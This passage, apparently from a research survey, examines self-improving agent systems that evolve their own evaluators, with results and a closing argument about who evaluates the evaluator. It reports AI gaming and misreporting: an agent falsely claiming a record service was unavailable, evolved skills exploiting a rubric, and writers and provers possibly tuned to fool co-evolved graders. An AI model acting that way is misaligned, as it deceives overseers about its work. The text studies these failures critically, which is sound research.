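A checkpoint cannot require more re-scoring than the number of evaluations so far. For a total budget of B evaluations, the last checkpoint therefore costs at most B, the one before it at most B/ρ, and the one before that at most B/ρ². Adding these up gives

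B + B/ρ + B/ρ² + … = ρB / (ρ − 1)

If B is 1,000 and ρ is 2, the limit is 2,000 re-scorings. The actual worst case is 1,023, the sum of the checkpoints 1, 2, 4, …, 512. If the system could replace its evaluator after every evaluation, the worst case would be 1 + 2 + … + 1,000, or 500,500.

The drawback is that mistakes late in a search last longer. The main runs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations and checkpoints at powers of two, so the last chance to replace an evaluator came at 8,192. If the writers then found a weakness in the current evaluator, they could exploit it for the remaining third of the search. Iacob and colleagues see the long final epochs as an advantage, because later evaluators have done better on the anchor and get more time to guide the search.

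### Guarantees within and across epochs

Within an epoch, the evaluator, the agents' code and the scoring rule stay fixed, so each agent has a fixed chance of passing each task. An agent's recorded success rate therefore approaches its true rate as evaluations accumulate. Iacob and colleagues prove that erasure makes every epoch an ordinary search with a fixed criterion, as the theory of the Huxley-Gödel Machine requires.

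According to that theory's main theorem, a search could reproduce the Gödel machine's choices, under simplifying assumptions, if it knew exactly how well each agent's descendants would eventually do. Real searches can only estimate this, so the theorem does not guarantee that an epoch will find a good agent. In practice, the criterion may also not stay fixed, for example if a company updates the language model behind an evaluator during the run.

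Across epochs, the guarantee covers only evaluators' scores on the anchor. The current evaluator is always one of the candidates, so an exact comparison on the full anchor can never select one with a lower score. If scores are estimated with errors of up to η, the new evaluator could be overrated by η and the old one underrated by η, so a replacement could lower the true score by as much as 2η, or 6 percentage points when η is 3 points. Even an exactly measured improvement on the anchor would not guarantee better judgements of other work, and anchor scores cannot reflect a quality that the labels do not record.

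Paper writers and provers are not guaranteed to improve from one epoch to the next. If a writer's acceptance rate drops from 60% to 40% after the reviewer is replaced, the writer may have got worse or the new reviewer may be stricter. Iacob and colleagues therefore pick a best writer for each epoch, then use a separate panel to compare the winners. Coding agents are easier to compare over time because the same executable tests score them in every epoch.

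### Small gains in coding

The main baseline in these experiments, HGM-H, combines the editable agents from *Hyperagents* with the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine and keeps its evaluators fixed.

DeepSWE is a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. With the language model set to low reasoning effort, the best coder from the Red Queen Gödel Machine solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the baseline's best coder and 68.8% for the same language model in a standard harness. On Polyglot, the Red Queen system reached 71.7% and the baseline 69.9%, and the Red Queen search used fewer tokens.

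The methods differ by only two or three tasks on each benchmark. Their scores correspond to 23 and 21 of the 28 held-out tasks on DeepSWE, and 119 and 116 of 166 on Polyglot. Each method also had only one search per benchmark, so chance could easily explain both gaps. However, too little computation does not explain the DeepSWE result, because the baseline search continued to about 2.5 billion tokens without finding a better coder.

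Iacob and colleagues credit the evolving code reviewer with giving the search a useful extra signal, but their data cast doubt on this for DeepSWE. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed the benchmark's tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The winning coder appeared while one of these lenient reviewers was in place. The final reviewer accepted only 19% of failing changes, compared with 85% of the same changes for its predecessors. But it also accepted only 47% of correct changes, compared with 89% for its predecessors.

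Shared code is a more plausible source of any real gain. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted code edits changed parts that both the coder and the reviewer used, or changed both roles at once. On Polyglot, about 90% of accepted edits changed shared code. Work on the reviewer could therefore improve the coder even if the reviewer's verdicts were uninformative, although no experiment separated the effect of shared code from that of the verdicts.

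### From walking to jumping

Another experiment changed the task instead of replacing the evaluator. The agents wrote reward functions, the scoring formulas used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. After 20 evaluations, some trials had an obstacle in its path, and after 50, some had a wider one. At the end, the best agent from each search wrote reward functions for a task it had not seen before, making the robot jump as high as possible.

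Iacob and colleagues ran five searches with the obstacles and five without. The robot's maximum torso height averaged 0.365 metres with obstacles and 0.306 without. All five searches with obstacles produced a jumping robot, as did three of the five without.

This supports changing the tasks, as POET does, more than changing the judges. But the harder tasks may not be necessary. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues reached 0.372 after searching with an unchanged walking task. However, they used a different language model, and Iacob and colleagues estimate that the *Hyperagents* search cost about four times as much.

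### Papers and proofs without an objective test

The largest gain was in paper writing, where no executable test exists. Four automated reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer and, on average, accepted 40.5% of those by the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those by the baseline's writer. Longer search explains little of the gap, since another Red Queen writer had reached 38.8% at about the same cost as the baseline.

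One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search and might have favoured that search's writers. Without that reviewer, Red Queen still leads the baseline, averaging 43.7% to 25.7%. A more serious problem is that the baseline's writer evolved under a fixed, hand-written reviewer called Sakana, which accepted only 1% of that writer's final papers and so gave the search little guidance. The baseline might have done better with a fixed reviewer of more suitable strictness. No human read the papers, so the results measure success with automated reviewers, not scientific quality.

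The proof results were mixed. Three automated graders marked proofs of 20 Olympiad problems out of 7.

| Prover | Average score | Proofs with full credit | Average score without the Red Queen grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen's best prover | 4.33 | 48.3% | 4.03 |
| Hand-built system | 4.07 | 55.0% | 4.08 |
| Fixed-evaluator baseline | 3.73 | 45.0% | 3.60 |

The Red Queen prover had the best average score because it wrote more proofs that were nearly complete, but the hand-built system earned full credit more often. The Red Queen prover's lead in average score disappears without the grader that evolved alongside it. That grader gave full credit to 60% of the Red Queen prover's proofs, while the other two gave full credit to 40% and 45%. All three graders gave full credit to 55% of the hand-built system's proofs. The Red Queen prover may have learned to satisfy its own grader's standards,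 though human marking would be needed to confirm this.

Another set of runs, using a different language model, compared versions of the system. The best prover scored 3.60 with the full method and 2.64 when the system never replaced its grader. With only 20 problems, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely (2.55 to 4.67 and 1.74 to 3.55). The full method's grader agreed with human grades 67.3% of the time, barely more than the 65.7% for a control in which the grader's code could evolve but the judge guiding the search stayed fixed.

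### Correcting leniency towards machine-written papers

Automated reviewers are often generous. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched conference reviews for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution". These phrases appeared in 94% of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 42% of 50 by Qwen and 32% of 50 by GPT, compared with 23% of 192 human reviews.

Studies disagree on whether such reviewers also favour machine-written papers. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ones. Automated reviewers gave the machine-written papers significantly higher scores, but human judges did not share this preference. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. At one of them, reviewers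 who used a language model gave human-written papers 0.25 points more than other reviewers did, and gave papers written with a model's help 0.63 points more. This apparent favouritism arose because reviews written with a model's help were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the papers written with such help were weak.

The two findings are compatible, because Li and colleagues studied fully automated papers and reviews, whereas most people in the conference data probably used a model for only part of the work. The Red Queen experiments are closer to the fully automated case. The baseline's evolved reviewer accepted 45% of human-written papers but between 64% and 86% of papers from the three evolved writers. General leniency towards weak papers is unlikely to explain this, since the reviewer predicted human decisions on human-written papers with 88% accuracy. Iacob and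 colleagues call the gap self-preference, but it could also be metric gaming, because the searches had selected the writers for high ratings from automated reviewers.

To correct it, the system collects the machine-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted. During the next epoch, challengers earn credit for rejecting them:

score = ½ × (accuracy on human papers that conferences accepted) + ¼ × (accuracy on human papers that conferences rejected) + ¼ × (share of the collected papers rejected)

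In practice, the system uses the cautious estimate of each term. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0 + ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, the same as one that accepts everything. A reviewer that correctly judges 80% of each kind of human paper and rejects half of the collected papers scores 0.725, so rejecting everything is not the best strategy.

The reviewer selected in this way accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of papers from the two Red Queen writers. Its accuracy on held-out human papers was 80%, down from 84% for a leading reviewer before the change. Most of the drop came from rejecting more good human papers. The reported rates imply that the new reviewer accepted about 31 of the 50 papers that conferences had accepted, while the earlier one accepted about 38.

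Equal acceptance rates show equal strictness only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human assessed the machine-written ones. The scoring rule also treats every collected paper as deserving rejection, whatever its merits. But the winning reviewer's instructions set general standards, such as a clear contribution and sound methods, and include a warning against being swayed by fluent writing. They do not include looking for signs of machine authorship.

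The collected papers also weaken the guarantee for evaluators. The collection changes after each replacement, so successive reviewers compete under different scoring rules. A challenger can win by rejecting more of the collected papers, even if it judges the human papers less accurately.

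## Evolving evaluators with few or no labelled examples

The Red Queen experiments had conference decisions, expert grades and past code reviews to use as anchors. Many jobs have no such records. A company that wants an agent to write market reports may have only a handful of reports labelled good or bad, or none. Three systems from 2026 evolve evaluators with so few labels or none.

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Double Ratchet, which builds a metric using ten labelled examples. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) alternates between rewriting a solver's instructions and a grader's. In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator inspects files and application data, and improves its procedures while the agent is still working on the task.

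| | Double Ratchet | DUET | Verify by Doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A combination of fault detectors, and the agent's skills | The written instructions of the solver and the grader | The instructions, checklists and skills of the agent and the evaluator |
| What stays fixed | The labelled examples | The language models and their tools | The language model, the task requirements, the reviewer and the rules for accepting changes |
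| What admits a new evaluator | Agreement with the ten labels and with a consensus on unlabelled outputs | An update agent's decision, within a limit on the number of edits | A reviewer's preference for its report in both orders |

### A metric built from ten labels

Double Ratchet runs two loops. One creates and revises the agent's skills, which are reusable instructions for a kind of task, and retires those that don't help. Retiring skills matters because agents often write useless ones. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which skills written by language models were no better than having no skills.

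The other loop evolves the metric by searching for combinations of small detectors whose results agree with the ten labelled examples. Each detector checks an output for one drawback. A hypothetical detector might flag a figure in a report that has no source. People can inspect the resulting combination more easily than a language model's overall verdict.

With only ten labels, a search can find metrics that match them all by luck. A metric that passes or fails outputs at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so a search that tried 5,000 such metrics would find about five that do. Double Ratchet therefore also favours metrics that fit a consensus on unlabelled outputs. It then audits the result against labelled examples held out from the search.

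Consensus alone would not be enough, because metrics that pass every output agree with each other perfectly. If half of the ten labelled examples are faulty, however, these metrics match only five of the labels. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on the labelled examples, the metric collapsed into a "vacuous detector". Removing the rules for creating, revising and retiring components did not cause this collapse.

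To measure how well the evolved metric guided the agent, they compared it with the best guidance available:

share retained = improvement using the evolved metric / improvement using correct answers or the best available rubric

On held-out tasks in programming, database queries and report writing, the metric retained 88% to 110% of the improvement that agents would have made using correct answers or, for reports, which had none, a rubric (a written list of criteria). For example, if correct answers would have raised an agent's score from 50 to 60, retaining 88% of the improvement would raise it to 58.8. A share above 100% may only reflect chance. The result for reports shows only how the metric did relative to the rubric, which might itself be flawed.

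In the report task, the evolved skills came to exploit the rubric. A separate judge found this, and one detector was enough to fix it. After the fix, another judge, which was given the task requirements, chose the evolved reports over the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it picked a winner.

Both results depend on the choice of judge. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compared two trained judges from different model families. Their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one judge scored higher tended to score lower with the other. A different outside judge might have missed the gaming in Double Ratchet, or preferred the original reports.

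### Other ways to use scarce feedback

*SkillLift* (2026) ranks skills with a rubric and occasionally checks the ranking against trusted scores. If the two rankings differ too much, a language model rewrites the rubric. For example, the rubric may rate two skills equally when their trusted scores differ, which means that the rubric is too weak. New criteria can refer only to what is visible in the text of the skills, so the model cannot copy correct answers into the rubric.

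*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses even less detailed feedback. One language-model session writes a skill, and a second writes tests for the skill's output without seeing its code or the first session's reasoning. Once the output passes all these tests, the system runs a hidden set of correct tests and tells both sessions only whether the skill passed. A failure means the second session's tests were too easy, so the second session writes harder ones.

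With the resulting skills, an agent passed 71.1% of the professional tasks in SkillsBench, 40.5 percentage points more than without skills. However, the system can run the hidden tests up to five times per task. It stops as soon as a skill passes them all and otherwise keeps the version that scored best. Some of the gain may therefore come from these repeated attempts.

### Updating the solver and the grader in turn

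In each round of DUET, the solver attempts a batch of tasks, and the grader gives each attempt a score and a written critique. A third agent, the update agent, then revises the grader's instructions in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's in even-numbered ones. Gao and colleagues alternate the revisions because changing both at once would make it hard to trace the effect of either.

DUET favours tasks whose scores have recently changed. After trying every task twice, it ranks them by

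priority = average recent change in score + √(c × log(length of the recent period) / number of recent changes recorded)

A task whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has a change of 0.3, while one that stays at 0.9 has a change of 0. A steady score suggests that the solver has either mastered the task or cannot yet make progress on it. The second term gives some priority to tasks that DUET has rarely tried recently, and the constant c (0.01 in the main experiments) sets its strength. The rule counts falls in score as well as rises, so an erratic grader could keep the search returning to the same task, like the noisy television described earlier.

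DUET doesn't test whether a new grader is better than the old one. It adopts the update agent's revision as long as the number of separate edits is within a limit, which is about four at first and later falls to two. A higher solver score under the new grader wouldn't show that the grader is better, because, as *DecoEvo* (2026) points out, the score also rises if the criteria become easier to satisfy. In the DecoEvo system, a language model writes a rubric for each question by following general instructions, which evolve. Revised instructions must do well on held-out checks of whether the rubrics cover the task's requirements and distinguish between responses. *DecoEvo* reports average scores 2.8% to 5.0% higher than those of SkillOpt, which improves only the solver. Because one language model plays every role, the checks can still miss whatever that model fails to detect.

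DUET's updates use no reference answers. By default, though, it uses a small labelled validation set, with 3 to 20 tasks per benchmark, to decide when to stop training and which versions of the solver and grader to keep.

Gao and colleagues tested DUET on four benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.8 for both agents. To test the grader, they gave it pairs of outputs, one at a time, and counted how often it scored the better output higher. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. The solver figures are percentages on each benchmark's own scale.

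| Benchmark | Solver before | Solver after | Solver trained with the benchmark's own grader | Grader before | Grader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 92.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 67.9 | 75.0 |
| Customer service | 80.3 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Professional workbooks (GDPval) | 47.6 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 68.4 | 78.5 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 72.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

The solver improved on all four benchmarks, but the grader improved clearly on only two. For those two, Gao and colleagues had chosen pairs in which the worse output looked better. For example, the worse financial answer contained more citations. The grader had apparently learned to rely less on appearances. Gao and colleagues list the lack of human judges as a limitation.

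DUET's solvers also beat those from SkillOpt and a similar method, GEPA, even when those methods trained with the benchmark's own grader. Most of this advantage probably comes from how DUET chooses tasks and revises instructions, because DUET did about as well when it used the benchmark's grader and never changed it. Gao and colleagues instead credit co-evolution.

Other results also suggest that the solver did not depend much on a better grader. When DUET took the financial tasks in a fixed order instead of following the changes in score, the grader ended at 62.7%, below its starting point, but the solver still reached 95.9%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, the customer-service solver rose from 83.3% to 89.6% while its grader fell from 74.1% to 73.6%. This may be because the update agent can correct a poor critique, since it is told to check the grader's critique against the solver's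 work and to search the web for good practice.

The grader seems to have depended more on the solver. With the solver frozen, grader updates raised agreement on the financial pairs only from 67.9% to 68.8%. Gao and colleagues suggest that a grader needs a changing solver to expose new kinds of mistakes.

### Checking files and records

DUET learns from a set of training tasks and applies what it learned to new ones. Verify by Doing works within a single task and resets its instructions before the next. The agent makes two attempts in each of three rounds, and the evaluator uses tools to check what the agent actually did.

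In one task, the agent had to send follow-up emails after a webinar and update customer records. It claimed that the record service was unavailable, and the first evaluator accepted the claim. In the next round, a revised agent updated the records. A revised evaluator looked up the saved data and found the update from the new attempt, but no matching record from the earlier one.

Before a revised evaluator can replace the current one, both inspect the same attempts and write separate reports. A reviewer with fixed instructions compares the reports on how well the evidence supports each finding and whether the criteria apply to the task. It compares them twice, with their order reversed the second time. The revised evaluator takes over only if the reviewer prefers its report both times. If the reviewer always favoured the first report, it would choose each report once, and the current evaluator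 would stay.

The system tests changes to the agent separately, adopting a revised agent only if that agent's own new output wins its comparisons. Otherwise, a better evaluator might select a good output from an earlier round, and the system would credit the revised agent with an output it did not produce.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on AutomationBench, a set of 600 workflow tasks in areas such as finance, sales and customer support. The table gives averages over three runs.

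| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% |
| Six attempts, with the initial evaluator choosing one | 31.2% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, adapted to work without labels | 33.7% |
| Verify by Doing without tool-based inspection | 34.3% |
| Verify by Doing without evaluator evolution | 35.4% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% |

Letting the evaluator evolve added 1.6 percentage points, less than the standard deviation between runs (about 1.9 points). It added 2.4 points on a set of banking tasks and 1.3 on professional documents, and these gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Still, all three gains are positive, which is some evidence that evolving the evaluator helps.

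A test with fixed outputs gives clearer evidence that the evaluator improved. Lin and colleagues had the initial and evolved evaluators choose among the same six existing attempts at each task. The initial evaluator's choices passed 31.2% of tasks and the evolved evaluator's passed 35.8%, a gain that must have come from better selection.

The comparison with the Red Queen Gödel Machine shows little about the original system because Lin and colleagues changed how it works. The original uses labelled anchors to replace its evaluators, while their version uses a model's assessment of whether an evaluator's findings followed from the evidence. They also allowed only six attempts per task, which they acknowledge may leave little of the original method's branching search.

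Comparing the reports in both orders protects against a preference for the first or second report, but not against mistakes that the evaluator and reviewer share. In the main experiments, the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, served as agent, evaluator and reviewer. In an invoicing task, the evaluator mistook a file's save time for the business date of the report, so it put all six invoices in the oldest overdue category and replaced a correct output with a wrong one. The system also adopted some revised agents that had produced worse outputs. Of the 201 adopted revisions whose output was measurably better or worse, 45 had a worse one.

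### Rubrics that evolve during model training

The systems above change instructions and checks but not the language model's weights. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses evolving rubrics to train the model itself. A single model, Qwen3-8B, learns both to answer questions and to write a rubric for each question. A smaller, fixed judge uses the rubric to score the answers.

Training switches between the two skills every 50 steps. In one phase, the model earns rewards for answers that score well. In the other, it earns rewards for rubrics that help the judge tell a better answer from a worse one:

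reward = 0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) + 0.3 × (1 if the rubric has the right format, otherwise 0)

If the judge gives the two answers 0.8 and 0.3, a correctly formatted rubric earns 0.65. A lenient rubric that gives both answers 0.9 earns only 0.3, so the model gains nothing by making its rubrics easier to satisfy.

Training also requires identifying the better answer in each pair without human labels. One method compares a current answer with one from earlier in training and assumes that the newer answer is better. Another assumes that an answer written with access to the rubric is better than one written without it. Either assumption could be wrong. If training introduced a flaw into the model's answers, the newer answers would contain it, and the rubrics might come to reward it.

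The trained model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Training with rubrics written by GPT-4.1 gave 66.7%, and rubrics from Qwen3-8B without rubric training gave 67.5%. Training with a reward model, which gives each answer a single score without written criteria, gave 59.7%. Yet that reward model had scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, which tests whether evaluators prefer the better of several answers. A high score on a fixed set of labelled examples therefore did not make it a good guide for training. Li and colleagues note that this matches earlier findings that models learn to exploit such scores.

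Training rubric writing seems to have added about one percentage point, and training it together with answering added about one more. In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, which describes the same line of work, joint training averaged 69.5%, while training rubric writing first and answering afterwards gave 68.4% to 68.7%.

Even a judge with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the model's size, worked well, averaging 70.0%. This is because the trained rubrics often contain the expected solution, so the judge only has to check whether an answer matches it. But the rubric writer has to know the solution. If it gets a problem wrong, its rubric may reward the same mistake.

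### How much outside information the systems needed

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that this limit applies to any judge without reference answers. Such a judge has to supply the standard itself, so it can evaluate answers only as well as it can solve the task. Outside information should therefore matter most where the judge lacks knowledge.

Unlike Double Ratchet, whose metric collapsed without labelled examples, DUET kept working without its validation labels. Gao and colleagues tested this on GDPval by running DUET for a fixed 50 rounds and keeping the final solver and grader. The solver reached 53.1%, compared with 52.2% in the default setting. The grader reached 74.0%, compared with 78.5%, but the difference is within the variation between runs, and the grader still improved on its starting point of 68.4%.

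The systems' different starting points may explain the contrast. Double Ratchet has to assemble a metric, and without labels little stops it from settling on one that measures nothing useful. DUET's grader starts as a capable language model that is already good at recognizing a sound workbook, and the updates only refine its instructions. The GDPval test also removed very little from DUET, because the validation set had only three tasks and never influenced the updates. The solver's files and the web still provided outside information.

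The AutomationBench results for Verify by Doing give a rough estimate of how much trusted feedback improves performance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine passed 42.6% of tasks when the benchmark's scores guided its search, and 31.8% with a fixed evaluator and no access to the scores, a difference of 10.8 points. Verify by Doing passed 37.0% without the scores, making up about half of that difference. The estimate probably overstates the value of feedback in ordinary use, because the guided search also used the scores to choose which output to submit.

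Removing tool-based inspection from Verify by Doing lowered the AutomationBench score by 2.7 points, while freezing the evaluator lowered it by 1.6. The saved records and file contents that inspection provides are also outside information, even though nobody has labelled them, and they seem to have mattered at least as much as improvements to the evaluator. But while a customer record can show whether an update happened, the evaluator still has to work out whether the task called for it.

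## Who evaluates the evaluator

A system that replaces its own evaluator has to decide whether the new one is better. The Red Queen Gödel Machine relies on human labels for this, and Verify by Doing relies on a reviewer whose instructions never change. But why should anyone trust the labels or the reviewer? Any answer appeals to a further standard, which is open to the same question. In steps, the argument is:

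1. A changed evaluator is an improvement only by some standard.
2. That standard is either fixed or open to change.
3. If it is fixed, every later evaluator depends on it, and nothing in the system checks it.
4. If it can change, a change to it is an improvement only by some further standard, and the argument returns to step 2.

Suppose a new code reviewer rejects more changes than the old one. It may be more careful or just harsher. We can find out by testing it on a set of labelled code changes, if the labels are accurate. If another model wrote the labels, someone has to check that model too.

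The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus made the same argument about standards of truth. He held that anyone who defends one must assume a standard, argue in a circle or justify each standard by another without end. Iacob and colleagues describe a version of this problem in their blog post. They write that training an evaluator on trusted examples "just moves the problem one level higher", because the agents eventually outgrow that evaluator too.

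An evaluator may become more accurate even if nobody can prove it. The regress limits what a system can establish about itself, since every claim of improvement rests on something the system has not checked. Designers can still choose which part goes unchecked, and some choices are much safer than others.

### What selects Γ

The notation in the survey by Zong and colleagues helps to locate the problem. They write S for the whole system of agents and environment, and τ for the record of what the agents did and observed. The evolution mechanism Ω produces the next state from these:

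Sₜ₊₁ = Ω(Sₜ, τₜ)

Ω settles what can change, when and where it changes, how the system makes new variants and how it judges them. The rule for evaluation is therefore one part of Ω. In most co-evolving systems, people write Ω and leave it alone. In what Zong and colleagues call meta co-evolution, a further process Γ revises it:

Ωₜ₊₁ = Γₜ(Sₜ, Ωₜ, τₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = Ωₜ₊₁(Sₜ, τₜ)

Γ has a time index, so it may change as well, and the survey describes it as "self-generated", but no equation gives the step from Γₜ to Γₜ₊₁. Adding one would require another process, and then something to select that process. Combining everything into a single mechanism that revises itself would use fewer symbols, but the notation still wouldn't distinguish good revisions from bad ones.

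Zong and colleagues discuss several systems that can alter their own evolution mechanism, and say the Red Queen Gödel Machine goes furthest. Yet its meta-agent cannot edit the harness, which contains the replacement rule, the anchor and the checkpoint schedule. The part of Γ that selects evaluators therefore stays as the researchers set it.

The survey's definition of open-endedness also contains a fixed standard. It requires that Ω keep changing and that the system's adaptive capability, written H(S, Ω), grow without limit. A system that switched forever between two evaluators would meet the first requirement and would fail the second only because H measures every state on one unchanging scale. Zong and colleagues do not say how to calculate H.

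### Where the regress can stop

A fixed anchor makes evaluators comparable over time, because every evaluator is scored on the same examples. It assumes that the labels are right and that the examples resemble the work the evaluator will later judge. The second assumption weakens as agents produce new kinds of work. An anchor also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because the top scorer may have been lucky. Suppose 100 challengers each have a true accuracy of 80%, and each judges 50 anchor examples independently. The best of them will probably get at least 46 right, or 92%, by luck. The cautious score described earlier lowers all their results but doesn't change their order, since they all judged the same number of examples. Testing the top scorer on newly labeled examples would show that its anchor score was too high.

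Designers can instead fix the rule for accepting changes, without fixing any examples. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works this way, since it adopts a new utility function only after proving it useful by the present one. Such a rule needs no labels, and it ensures that each evaluator was acceptable by its predecessor's standard. However, a series of acceptable changes can produce an evaluator that the original would have rejected. If a rule admits any new evaluator that agrees with the current one on at least 95 of 100 test cases, twenty permitted replacements could reverse all 100 verdicts. Comparing each new evaluator with the original would prevent this, but it would make the original an anchor.

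Another proposal is to let the parts of a system test each other. *Escher-Loop* describes a population of task agents that solve problems and a population of optimizer agents that rewrite both the task agents and themselves. The system compares the scores of newly made task agents and counts the results as wins and losses for the optimizers. The optimizers need no separate evaluation, so testing them adds no overhead. However, the published experiments used mathematical optimization problems scored by a formula outside the loop, so the system did not set its own standard for what counts as better.

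A loop with no such connection can settle on anything its members agree on, as Double Ratchet did when its metrics lost their labelled examples. The best defence of loops comes from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared knowledge to a ship that sailors rebuild at sea, replacing one plank while they stand on the others. This works if the planks do not all rot in the same way, but when one language model is used as agent, judge and reviewer, all three may well have the same flaws. De Jong and Pollack's theorem gives a precise condition for mutual tests to track hidden qualities, but it requires every real advantage to show up in some possible test.

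Selection by survival in an environment needs no judge. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) uses the example of Tierra, a simulated world from 1991 in which self-copying programs compete in a shared memory and those that copy themselves persist. The programs have no written score to game. This approach assumes that persistence correlates with something people value. Tierra evolved parasites, then parasites of those parasites, which are interesting to biologists but would not help someone who wanted useful software. People also wrote Tierra's rules, so the selection still depends on human choices.

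The remaining option is for people to keep judging the results. They can notice faults that nobody thought to specify, as Karl Sims did when virtual creatures gained speed by falling over. But they need time to look and must be able to understand what they see. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that interactive search can require too much human input to be practical. They suggest training models of human preferences to provide that input, which would mean relying on a learned evaluator again.

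Human standards can also change. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) worry in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that a system may learn to mislead the people who judge it, or that long exposure to its output may shift what people approve of. Approval could then rise because the judges had changed. One safeguard is to have people who have never worked with the system periodically judge a sample of its output.

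### Campbell's nested selectors

The psychologist Donald Campbell's 1974 essay "Evolutionary Epistemology" gives an account of where standards come from. Campbell held that knowledge grows through blind variation and selective retention. One process produces trials with no information about which will succeed, and another keeps the successes. In the simplest case the world selects directly, as when an animal eats a poisonous berry and dies. Because learning this way is slow and can be fatal, evolution has favoured animals with internal substitutes, such as a bitter taste that makes the animal spit the berry out. Campbell called these substitutes vicarious selectors.

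The selectors are nested. Natural selection shapes taste and pain, which in turn select an animal's habits during its life. Memory and imagination allow some animals to reject a plan before acting on it. People also use language and science to select among ideas. Each inner selector works faster and uses fewer resources than the one around it, and its choices are effectively predictions of what the outer selector would have kept.

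Automated search has a similar structure. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, an AI reviewer selects papers and is itself selected using past conference decisions. Human referees made those decisions, and they had learned their standards from other researchers and from seeing which earlier work held up.

As an account of causes, this does end the regress, because the outermost selector involves no judgement that anyone would have to vouch for. A dead animal leaves no more offspring, whether or not anyone thinks it should.

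Survival is a weak justification for a criterion, because it shows only that the criterion worked well enough under past conditions. Sweetness once indicated energy, but saccharin is sweet and provides none. Ecoffet and colleagues make the same point about appetite in general and note that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

A defender of Campbell could reply that a standard can have no better credentials than a long record of success, which seems right where everyone agrees on the goal, as with avoiding poison. In an artificial system, though, people choose much of the outermost selector. They decide whether an agent's survival depends on customers paying for it, experts approving of it or a simulator keeping it running. Campbell's account can help predict which evaluators would arise under each arrangement, but it gives no reason to prefer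 one arrangement to another. He offered it mainly as a description of how people and animals come to know things. It explains how standards arise and why a well-tested one deserves some trust, but it does not answer step 4 of the regress.

A practical question is how often the outer selector acts on the inner one. Campbell also proposed a law about social statistics: the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more they distort both the number and the process it was meant to monitor. If a reviewer selects thousands of papers between comparisons with human decisions, the writers get thousands of chances to find its weaknesses.

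### Whether an anchor should be a target or a constraint

Iacob and colleagues compare a fixed test to a ceiling and a freely changing test to a building with no floor, and their anchor supplies the floor. They acknowledge that the anchor also confines evaluation to what the labels can already measure, and that supervision from a benchmark alone may limit how good an evaluator can become. They propose demoting the anchor "from target to guardrail" and adding richer objectives on top of it.

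Let Q be an evaluator's accuracy on the anchor and N its score on the new objective. The two uses of the anchor are then:

target: choose the evaluator with the highest Q

guardrail: choose the evaluator with the highest N among those with Q ≥ q₀

Here q₀ is the lowest acceptable accuracy. Iacob and colleagues' first example is the reviewer that earned extra credit for rejecting machine-written papers. The rule that selected it was a weighted sum, which, unlike a guardrail, lets a gain on one term offset a loss on another. Suppose reviewer A judges 80% of human-written papers correctly and rejects 50% of machine-written ones, while reviewer B manages 70% and 90%. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the sum is 0.725 for A and 0.75 for B, so the rule selects B. A guardrail requiring 75% accuracy on human-written papers would exclude B.

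If the guardrail allows each new evaluator to be two points less accurate than its predecessor, ten replacements can lose 20 points. A fixed minimum prevents this, but it doesn't reward accuracy above the minimum, so a search may let accuracy fall to that level to get a higher N.

Iacob and colleagues argue that the system will diverge unless the criterion retains ground truth in some form. DUET is a possible counterexample because it still improved without its validation labels. But the language model behind its grader was trained on a vast amount of human work, so the grader started with standards that are hard to inspect. DUET is therefore better evidence that ground truth can be implicit than that a system can do without it.

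Evidence that an added objective has made the evaluator better has to come from something that neither rule used. Anchor accuracy cannot show it, because the objective was added to go beyond the anchor, and neither can a higher N, because the search selected for it.

One could test the new paper reviewer by mixing machine-written papers that the old reviewer accepted and the new one rejected with papers that both accepted, then having experts rate them all without knowing where each came from. If the experts gave lower ratings to the papers that the new reviewer had rejected, it would have found a real fault. If they saw no difference, it would only have become stricter towards machine writing. Nobody has run this test. For a code reviewer, the obvious evidence is which approved changes programmers later had to reverse or repair.

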